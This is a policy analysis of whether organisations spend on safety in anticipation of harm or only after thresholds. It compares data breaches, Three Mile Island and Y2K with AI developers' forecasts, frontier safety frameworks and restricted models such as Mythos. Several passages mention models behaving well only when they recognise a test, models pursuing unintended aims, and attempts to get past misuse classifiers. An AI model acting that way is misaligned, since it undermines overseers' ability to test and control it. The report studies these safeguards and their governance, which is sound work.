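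Hajizada and colleagues counted products rather than spending, so an organisation that paid for a better version of the same firewall would show no change. They had only one year of data from before the attacks, so they could not check whether the two groups had been changing at the same rate. They also could not tell whether victims responded within weeks or took two years. Victims bought more from large suppliers, but the researchers could not tell whether those products were better.

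Job advertisements give a clearer idea of timing. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) combines a record of US data breaches with firms' online job postings. Because the breaches happened at different times, the paper could compare firms that had just announced one with firms that had not. A breach made a firm two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement.

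Breaches of paper records and other physical data, which a cybersecurity specialist could not have prevented, had no such effect on cybersecurity hiring. A general increase in hiring would probably have appeared after both types of breach.

Firms also became about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff. Bana and colleagues call this "symbolic" hiring because it deals with the consequences of a breach without fixing the weakness that allowed it. When a breach attracted a lot of news coverage and online searches, firms shifted towards advertising for cybersecurity staff. But most breaches attract little attention, and they cite research showing that listed companies time their breach announcements for busy news days. Their study has the same weaknesses as any count of job advertisements, and it would miss firms that paid a contractor.

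Wang, Peng and colleagues, in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, tested two opposite responses to failure, learning from it and becoming more rigid under threat. Hajizada and colleagues report that the study found both. Breached firms spent more intensively on information technology but started fewer new projects. In other research that Hajizada and colleagues review, firms increased their security investment more when a breach was costly or when outsiders had discovered it.

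Firms that have not had a breach react too, though the evidence is mostly about things other than security spending. *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022) found that unbreached firms had fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls after breaches at similar companies. *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* reports that firms also keep more cash after an attack on a similar firm, which prepares them for a loss but does not make one less likely. The thesis *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills* found that firms' preferences for directors with computing skills changed after the breaches at the retailer Target and the credit agency Equifax. According to the thesis, the risks to the firms themselves had not changed, so the publicity had probably made an existing danger harder to ignore.

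Bana and colleagues cite a 2014 study which found that security investments made before a breach were cheaper and more effective than those made afterwards. They add that firms still make most of these investments after a breach, but the research they cite for this dates from 2003 and may no longer describe large companies.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a misleading light in the control room. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped.

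The nuclear industry had a near miss before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the cooling water, as later happened at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the fault in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions because the same mistake could be much worse at full power. The company had not sent new instructions to Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

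In October 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the American nuclear industry to set and police its own safety standards. By December the owners of the country's nuclear plants had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit and grade every plant, and it circulates reports of faults so that other plants can correct them. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

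All but one of these companies were reacting to another company's accident. They had a strong interest in each other's safety, because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every plant. A federal law also required them to share the cost of a serious accident at any American reactor. But that law predated 1979, so a shared financial interest had not been enough to make them create such a body earlier.

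Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following two decades. It is hard to tell how much the institute contributed, because every US plant was also subject to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tightened its rules over the same period.

### The year-2000 fault

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily to fix this before it could do serious damage. In November 1999 the US Commerce Department put the cost to the United States at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001.

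The repair of the year 2000 computer bug is one of the clearest examples of a large anticipatory response, but it was not particularly early. Programmers had warned of the bug since the 1970s, but most companies did not start repairs until the second half of the 1990s. By then a few problems had already appeared, such as shop terminals that rejected payment cards with an expiry date in 2000.

The forecast was also unusually easy to check, because an engineer could set a spare computer's clock to 31 December 1999, wait for midnight and see what failed. An AI developer cannot run a similar test on a model it has not yet built. For a company that ran the clock test, the repairs were closer to a threshold response.

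Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics argued that companies had wasted much of the money they spent fixing the Y2K bug, since countries that had prepared less, such as Italy, also avoided disaster. Defenders replied that the repairs had worked, and that countries that did little had benefited from corrected software sold around the world. A successful precaution and an unnecessary one can look the same afterwards, which makes it hard for managers to prove that early safety spending was worthwhile.

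### What seems to favour early action

The year-2000 fault had a fixed date and a known remedy. Many companies also had a duty to act, because bank regulators set deadlines for repairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies in 1998 to disclose their costs and readiness. After Davis-Besse, better instructions were the remedy, but there was no deadline and the warning got lost inside the company. Protection against ransomware was on sale long before most victims needed it, but they had no date to prepare for either. A known remedy therefore does not seem to be enough. Only one of these cases had a fixed date, so they cannot show how much of the difference the date made.

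AI development has no fixed deadline like the 1 January 2000 deadline for Y2K repairs. Forecasts of when a dangerous capability will arrive give a range of dates that changes over time. A planned release can serve as a deadline for safeguards, but the developer chooses that date and may feel competitive pressure to release the model before the safeguards are ready.

Developers know how to build misuse filters and protect a model's weights. Attackers will look for ways around both, whereas a date needs correcting only once. Developers have no comparably reliable remedy for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

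AI developers have only a partial duty to act. Many have promised safeguards at particular capability thresholds, but they wrote those policies themselves and can rewrite them. The nuclear institute, which plant owners set up only after a reactor had partly melted, also began as a voluntary body, but its members answered to a regulator that could shut their plants. Like the nuclear owners, AI developers are exposed to each other's mistakes, since harm caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them.

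## Have forecasts of AI progress changed what developers spend?

The clearest case of a developer committing safety resources because of a forecast is OpenAI's Superalignment team. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced the team and set it a four-year deadline to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people.

### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade, and that it had no way to control such a system. Its existing methods relied on human supervision, which would stop working once a model was much smarter than its supervisors. OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time.

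OpenAI's announcement cites no incident or test result, so the response was anticipatory, at least as OpenAI explained it. In a footnote, OpenAI says the speed of development is very uncertain and gives that as its reason for preparing for the harder case. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out in the previous eight months, and their success may have influenced managers more than any estimate of dates.

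Jan Leike, the new team's co-leader, said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined it, and called the computing pledge the largest investment in alignment ever made (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023).

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it had about 25 members left. Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its computing came out of the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and between reviews they routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But Leike had said publicly when he resigned that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

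One of the six said that OpenAI never defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If the computing OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year, the team would get 80 units over four years on the first reading and 20 on the second. Even on the first reading, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI added computing. If OpenAI's computing tripled every year, the team's 20 units a year would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to less than 1% in the fourth.

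Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive with the support of Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader. Another said it had existed from the start. In neither account did OpenAI decide that superintelligence was further away. If the forecast had determined the budget, the team should have kept its computing power for as long as the forecast stood. It seems more likely that OpenAI set up the team because of the forecast, but gave the forecast less weight each quarter when other teams wanted the same chips.

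After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasise testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. In effect, OpenAI was moving from anticipatory responses towards threshold responses.

### Public forecasts and how far they have moved

The Superalignment pledge followed a forecast, but not a measurable revision of one. Measuring a revision requires repeated forecasts on the same question from the same source, which four public series come close to providing.

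METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) gives 41 minutes for OpenAI's o1, the best model at the end of 2024, and 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year later, slightly more than quadrupling.

These measurements become a forecast only when somebody extends the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates were nearer four months. The time horizon was 2 hours 53 minutes in December 2025, and it needs almost six more doublings to reach a month of a programmer's work. That would happen in about May 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or a year and a half sooner,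 in November 2027, if each takes four.

METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The correction was unrelated to AI progress, so it would have suited a statistical test, but it was too small to be much use. At a doubling time of four months, even a 20% cut delays the forecast by little more than a month. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the series became least precise just before the pauses of that summer and autumn.

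The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes people in 2027. In late 2025 its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own forecast to a later date. According to *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, by the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, Kokotajlo now thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, would probably not arrive this decade. This is the most prominent such revision. Its size is hard to state because the year in which a scenario is set can differ from its author's median forecast, the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.

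The group was still concerned a year later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) called slowing down "extremely necessary and urgent" in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and referred readers to the group's new timelines update.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions). In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. The 18-year gap between the experts and Metaculus is partly due to different definitions. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every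 occupation that is mainly non-physical.

Metaculus is useful for studying company budgets because it has a forecast value for every day, so a researcher can look for sharp movements. But the group of people making the forecasts changes over time. Revisions in a survey with a fixed panel and fixed wording better reflect changes of opinion, but there are too few of them for this kind of study.

### Does spending follow forecasts in both directions?

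If forecasts drive safety spending, it should rise when forecasters expect advanced AI sooner, and fall or grow more slowly when they expect it later. A fall or slowdown would be much stronger evidence than a rise, because almost everything at these companies has been growing and safety spending might have risen regardless of forecasts.

Without published safety budgets, a researcher can set only scattered decisions beside these forecasts.

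| Forecast news | Direction | Nearest dated change at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025: Kokotajlo moves his forecast back | Later | February 2026: Anthropic weakens its pledge to pause |
| January to June 2026: estimates of METR's doubling time fall to three or four months | Earlier | February to June 2026: Anthropic holds back its Mythos model |
| Autumn 2026: METR finds faster progress at Anthropic | Earlier | October and November 2026: Anthropic discloses a training delay and staff transfers |

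The first row looks like what the check predicts. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and in February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor. But Semafor's report on the change, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, points to competition as the reason. Nobody seems to have shown that Anthropic's managers had come to expect powerful AI later. Weakening a promise is also different from cutting spending, and Anthropic's total staff was growing quickly at the time.

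Forecasts also explain the second row poorly. Anthropic held Mythos back because of what the finished model could do to computer networks, so this was a threshold response. No developer is known to have increased its safety budget or expanded its safety team after METR's January estimate.

The last row has the opposite problem, since several things happened at once. METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated, WPXI reports, that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the historical trend and notes that other explanations remain possible. The changes at Anthropic came after both this acceleration and the Hugging Face break-in. Since METR worked from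 the company's own records, managers could also have seen the acceleration well before METR's estimate became public.

The check finds little sign that public forecasts change spending, but it is weak because there is only one prominent case of forecast timelines lengthening. Companies do not usually dismiss specialists as soon as timelines lengthen, so a real response might appear only as slower hiring a year later, and by then the timelines had shortened again.

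### What companies forecast for themselves

Managers may pay more attention to their own predictions, which draw on information that outsiders lack. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can handle was doubling roughly every four months. It predicted that if this continued, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company can reach this target sooner by working harder, so it is weaker evidence of what managers expect than a forecast would be. Progress towards it can still be measured. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in March 2026 and 46% in October.

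Neither the prediction nor the target came with a known safety budget. When companies have cited a forecast to explain a decision, the decision has often been about something other than safety spending. In March 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that AI might soon automate most technical work and that the company might slow its hiring to avoid layoffs later, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. He tied the forecast directly to staffing, but not to safety staffing. It does not seem to have slowed hiring much, since the company's headcount grew fast afterwards.

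Amodei's dates don't clearly show whether he revised his forecast. According to Infobae, he thought in mid-2025 that AI could transform society as early as 2026 and almost certainly would before 2030. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "powerful AI" was likely if established trends continued for another year or two, which means 2027 or 2028. He may have moved his forecast a year later, or he may have given the earliest plausible date the first time and a likely one the second.

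Amodei's 2026 essay shows how he thinks forecasts should be used, at least in law. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic believed that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself. But the company could not tell what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and it feared that detailed laws would miss the real dangers. It therefore supported transparency rules, which would produce evidence and make it easier to act later. Amodei now wants binding rules because, in his words, "the risks are clearly here". His main example is what Mythos Preview, a model that already existed, showed about hacking.

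On legislation, Amodei treats a forecast as a reason for cheap preparation and a demonstrated capability as a reason for expensive measures. He may require less evidence for Anthropic's own spending, since a company can reverse its decisions more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

A few decisions about safeguards and restraint rest on a stated forecast. OpenAI's early biology safeguards of 2025 are one example. Another is Anthropic's rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches describes the rule alongside Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which he justifies by saying that AI may soon be able to build its own successor. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

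Public calls to slow down are weaker evidence, because they may not describe a developer's own plans. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, Amodei's essay calling for pacing the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist tried to connect a forecast to a commitment by releasing OpenAI's record on a training measure called perplexity and asking developers to agree on limits based partly on it (Pachocki, 2026).

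A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. The abilities in this table are those OpenAI associates with each score, as listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The probabilities are typical values calculated from the scores as exp(−loss), assuming natural logarithms.

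| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

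Pachocki expects more sudden changes in the last range. He thinks AI research could see a jump like the one in mathematics, with many pretraining advances in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He also expects safety tests to become less reliable as models become more aware of being tested. He therefore wants developers to promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Altman supported the idea.

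Developers would set such a limit based on what they expect beyond it, and would stop when a measurement showed they had reached it. Unlike an ordinary capability threshold, it wouldn't require anyone to know which dangerous ability was coming. It would also give companies some warning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

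The perplexity measure ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although later training had made the models far more useful. The length of tasks that OpenAI's best models could complete, as measured by METR, quadrupled in 2025. A perplexity limit set in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

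Loss scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, but one uses four-character tokens and the other uses five-character tokens. If the first scores 0.80 per token, the second scores 1.00 and looks much weaker. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's tokens and test text, and reported 0.819 for its own base model, close to the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring loss per byte would remove the effect of different tokens, but companies would still need to use the same test set.

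Larsen and colleagues think a simple perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways to slow development. They worry that companies could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be within the limit.

OpenAI's curve falls steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's recent shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text to test on.

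Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but said loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The limits were still a proposal at that point, so they had not changed any developer's spending or schedule.

### Is a forecast good enough to spend money on?

In mid-2026, forecasts of when AGI would arrive ranged from a year or two away to 25 years away, so a developer that wanted to follow them would have to choose among them. Marcus argues that American policy and much of the economy had come to depend on a date that no sound analysis supported. He also thinks that predictions of imminent AGI serve as advertising for companies that need to raise money. A safety team justified by such a forecast could lose support when the predicted date is pushed back.

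Forecasters have also predicted too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Transformer notes that much of the public debate in 2025 was about whether AI was slowing down, even though METR's measure rose fourfold that year.

Even with an accurate forecast of when AI will advance, a company may not know which safeguards to build. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI does not know which abilities will appear next and may not be testing for them. A forecast of general progress can justify hiring more people to monitor models, but it helps little in choosing between a biology filter and a hacking filter.

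Disagreement about dates matters less when preparation is cheap. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and starting now costs $50 million more than waiting. If a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguard is ready, the company expects to lose $1 billion. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance that waiting leads to this loss is above 5%. Three forecasters who put that chance at 10%, 25% and 60% should all advise the company to start. A long pause that costs $400 million would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 40%, so only the third forecaster would recommend it.

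This may be why forecasts more often lead to research teams and early safeguards than to long delays. OpenAI used similar reasoning in a 2023 footnote, which treated uncertainty about the speed of AI progress as a reason to prepare for the harder case.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop. He recommends that companies adopt rough safety commitments early, then test and correct them as they would a product. Early versions will often be vague and poorly justified, so he suggests that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it left open. By that standard, a safety budget based on an uncertain forecast is defensible if managers revisit it when the forecast changes. OpenAI did review the Superalignment team's computing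 allocation every quarter, but according to Kahn, other demands for the chips kept taking priority over the team's.

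## When have developers restricted a model before it did harm?

OpenAI already had a written procedure for testing models when its leaders put more weight on testing in 2024. Such procedures, known as safety frameworks, set out a developer's if-then commitments. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

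### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) shows the usual steps, here with biological weapons as the example.

1. Name the danger. OpenAI works out how a model could lead to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One route is a novice who uses a model to make a known pathogen.
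2. Set a threshold. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, or could carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help.
3. Test the model. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses, because it wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If the results are unclear, it can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials.
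4. Decide. A group of senior staff reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.
5. Add safeguards or hold back. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

The fourth step involves a lot of judgement. The High threshold doesn't specify how many novices a model must help, or how much, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same results.

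By mid-2026, the three best-known frameworks differed mainly in what each company had to do before a model reached a threshold, and in how much its commitments depended on what its rivals did.

| | Anthropic, version 3 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
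| Before a threshold | Public safety goals that are not binding | Safeguard work starts once a model "appears likely" to cross | Early warning tests and, since April 2026, a lower set of thresholds |
| After a threshold | A published argument about whether the benefits justify the risk | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | A reviewed safety argument before release, and protection of the model's weights |
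| Role of rivals | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them | Rivals' capabilities and safeguards count when Google judges a risk |

### Which frameworks require a developer to look ahead?

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), staff set an "alert threshold" below each dangerous capability level, low enough to give a warning before a model could reach that level between tests. They can lower the threshold if models start improving faster.

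Developers need a forecast to decide how far below the dangerous score to set an alert. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, and staff run the test every three months. An alert at 65 is just low enough, because scores rise 15 points between tests. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the alert has to move down to 50. It has to be lower still if developers need time to build a safeguard. If that takes nine months at the original 5 points a month, work has to start at 35, when the model may look harmless.

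Google DeepMind (2025) says that, as part of normal development, it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A member of the research group GovAI, reviewing the change in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the earlier trigger but pointed out that Google had not explained how significant and severe harm differ in practice or specified who could block a release.

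OpenAI has the most direct requirement to prepare. Staff must start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has formally decided that it has. Models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level need extra protection during development. The first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), included forecasting among the company's tasks, and OpenAI's Aleksander Madry described it in a statement to the US Senate.

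Anthropic has moved away from fixed requirements of this kind. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records two earlier steps. In October 2024 the company replaced a fixed sixfold safety buffer with informal estimates of how much its models would improve with further progress, because it did not think the science of testing could support a precise figure. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current level.

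None of the three companies commits in its framework to a safety budget, a number of staff or a minimum lead time, so a developer could assign two people or two hundred and still comply with a duty to prepare.

### Six cases, 2019 to June 2026

| Model | What the developer did | Evidence it had | Known cost | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | OpenAI released four sizes in turn, the largest last | Samples of convincing text | Small, as it was not a commercial product | Threshold, partly anticipatory |
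| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Anthropic delayed the release for more tests | A worrying result on biological weapons | About ten days, according to press reports | Threshold |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards | Tests that could not rule out dangerous help | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic | Threshold, after anticipatory work |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology | No proof, but OpenAI could not rule it out | No known figure | Threshold, after anticipatory work |
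| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High in hacking | No proof, but OpenAI could not rule it out | No known figure | Threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations | The model found and exploited serious software flaws | Up to $100 million of free use, plus lost sales | Threshold |

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce false news, spam and impersonations. No framework yet existed that set a threshold for such decisions. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment, because it expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules about publishing stronger models.

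If OpenAI wanted to keep the model out of other hands, the delay worked for less time than it had hoped. In August 2019 two graduate students recreated the largest version with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released its own in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey it cited, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version, which was already public.

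Anthropic's delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much shorter. A trial had suggested that the model might help people make biological weapons, so the company held the release while staff investigated. They concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic released it with its ordinary ones. In the model's safety report, the company also forecast a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger protection.

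On 22 May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. The safeguards were meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse and the theft of model weights. The main safeguard against misuse was a pair of classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

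Anthropic (2026) says it introduced ASL-3 at "reasonable costs" to the company's operation, but gives no sum. Its research paper on an early version of the classifiers reports that they cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's defences from 86% to 4.4%, raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion a year on running a model would pay another $237 million. Anthropic may have made the version it installed in May cheaper, but a "reasonable" cost to a large developer can still be a large amount of money.

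OpenAI's two precautionary ratings led to safeguards rather than delay. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, to paying customers on the day it announced the High rating. The safeguards included monitors that checked conversations about biology.

The rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. Safety experts accused the company of leaving out safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that autonomy.

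The framework's wording supports both sides. OpenAI describes the risk as hacking ability combined with autonomy. But its list of required safeguards for High hacking ability includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, and doesn't make this depend on autonomy. An outsider can't settle the argument from the text, and OpenAI's staff decide how to interpret it.

### Mythos and the cost of holding back

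Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of restraint among the six. Anthropic had withheld the model since February 2026, and on 7 April it announced that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It later announced that it would extend access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The company said it needed better safeguards against misuse for hacking before it could release such models widely.

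Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million of free use, about 0.6% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The real cost was probably lower, since running a model costs less than buying access to it. Lost sales may have cost far more, but any figure Anthropic gives for them depends on its own guess about purchases that never took place. Some customers who wanted Mythos will have bought another Claude model instead. If the company was short of chips, holding back a large model also freed chips to serve those customers.

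Anthropic's framework did not require this restraint, since neither *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) nor version 3.4 has a threshold for hacking ability. The managers acted on a capability they had measured. Five days before the announcement, the company had added a note to the policy saying that it might pause development or release in situations the policy did not cover. It called the change mostly a clarification. The managers already had the model, so they may have had it in mind, though the dates alone can't show that.

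### Did the safeguards come before the tests?

In all six cases the developer had a finished or nearly finished model before it acted. This does not show that companies mostly respond to thresholds, because a table of restricted models is bound to leave out models that were never trained. If a forecast led a company never to train a dangerous model, there would be no release to delay and probably no announcement, so the decision would not appear in the table.

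Safeguards are a better test, because a company can build them before it has a model that needs them. Anthropic's classifiers are the best counterexample. The company described the ASL-3 level in September 2023 and published its paper on the classifiers at the start of 2025, after outsiders had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat an earlier version. The work must have begun before the February tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and well before the May tests of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says it developed the classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. If so, it paid for most of this safeguard in anticipation, and the test result only determined when it had to switch the classifiers on.

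OpenAI's work on biology followed a similar pattern. It put early safeguards on o3 and made its June 2025 prediction before it rated ChatGPT agent High in July. It also warned about hacking in December 2025, when it reported that its models' success rate on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, and it released GPT-5.3-Codex two months later.

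The developers made all of these forecasts themselves, and based at least the later ones on tests of weaker models. The forecasts are evidence that developers can prepare before a capability arrives, but not that they respond to outside forecasters. This evidence comes from the companies themselves and includes no budgets showing how much they spent before each test.

In 2025 Anthropic had its biology classifiers ready and could release Claude Opus 4 with them. In 2026 it did not think its hacking safeguards were good enough for Mythos, so it restricted the whole model. One comparison can't establish a pattern, but this one fits the idea that investing in safeguards early reduces the need to restrict models later.

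On 14 May 2025, eight days before its ASL-3 safeguards came into force, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the safeguards had to protect against. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill and access to steal the weights. Anthropic explained that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. That may be right, but changing the standard so close to the deadline gives outsiders reason to suspect that Anthropic was not ready to meet it.

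### What happens if a rival has weaker safeguards?

All three companies allow themselves to take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that this had happened and would announce the change publicly. It would also have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

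Google DeepMind's version has fewer conditions. When judging whether a model is safe enough to release, its staff can consider whether a similar public model has weaker protection, because releasing Google's would then add less risk. The company argues that some safeguards benefit society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. Its first framework already let the company choose between pausing further work and introducing other measures, such as more precise tests, if safeguards were not ready in time.

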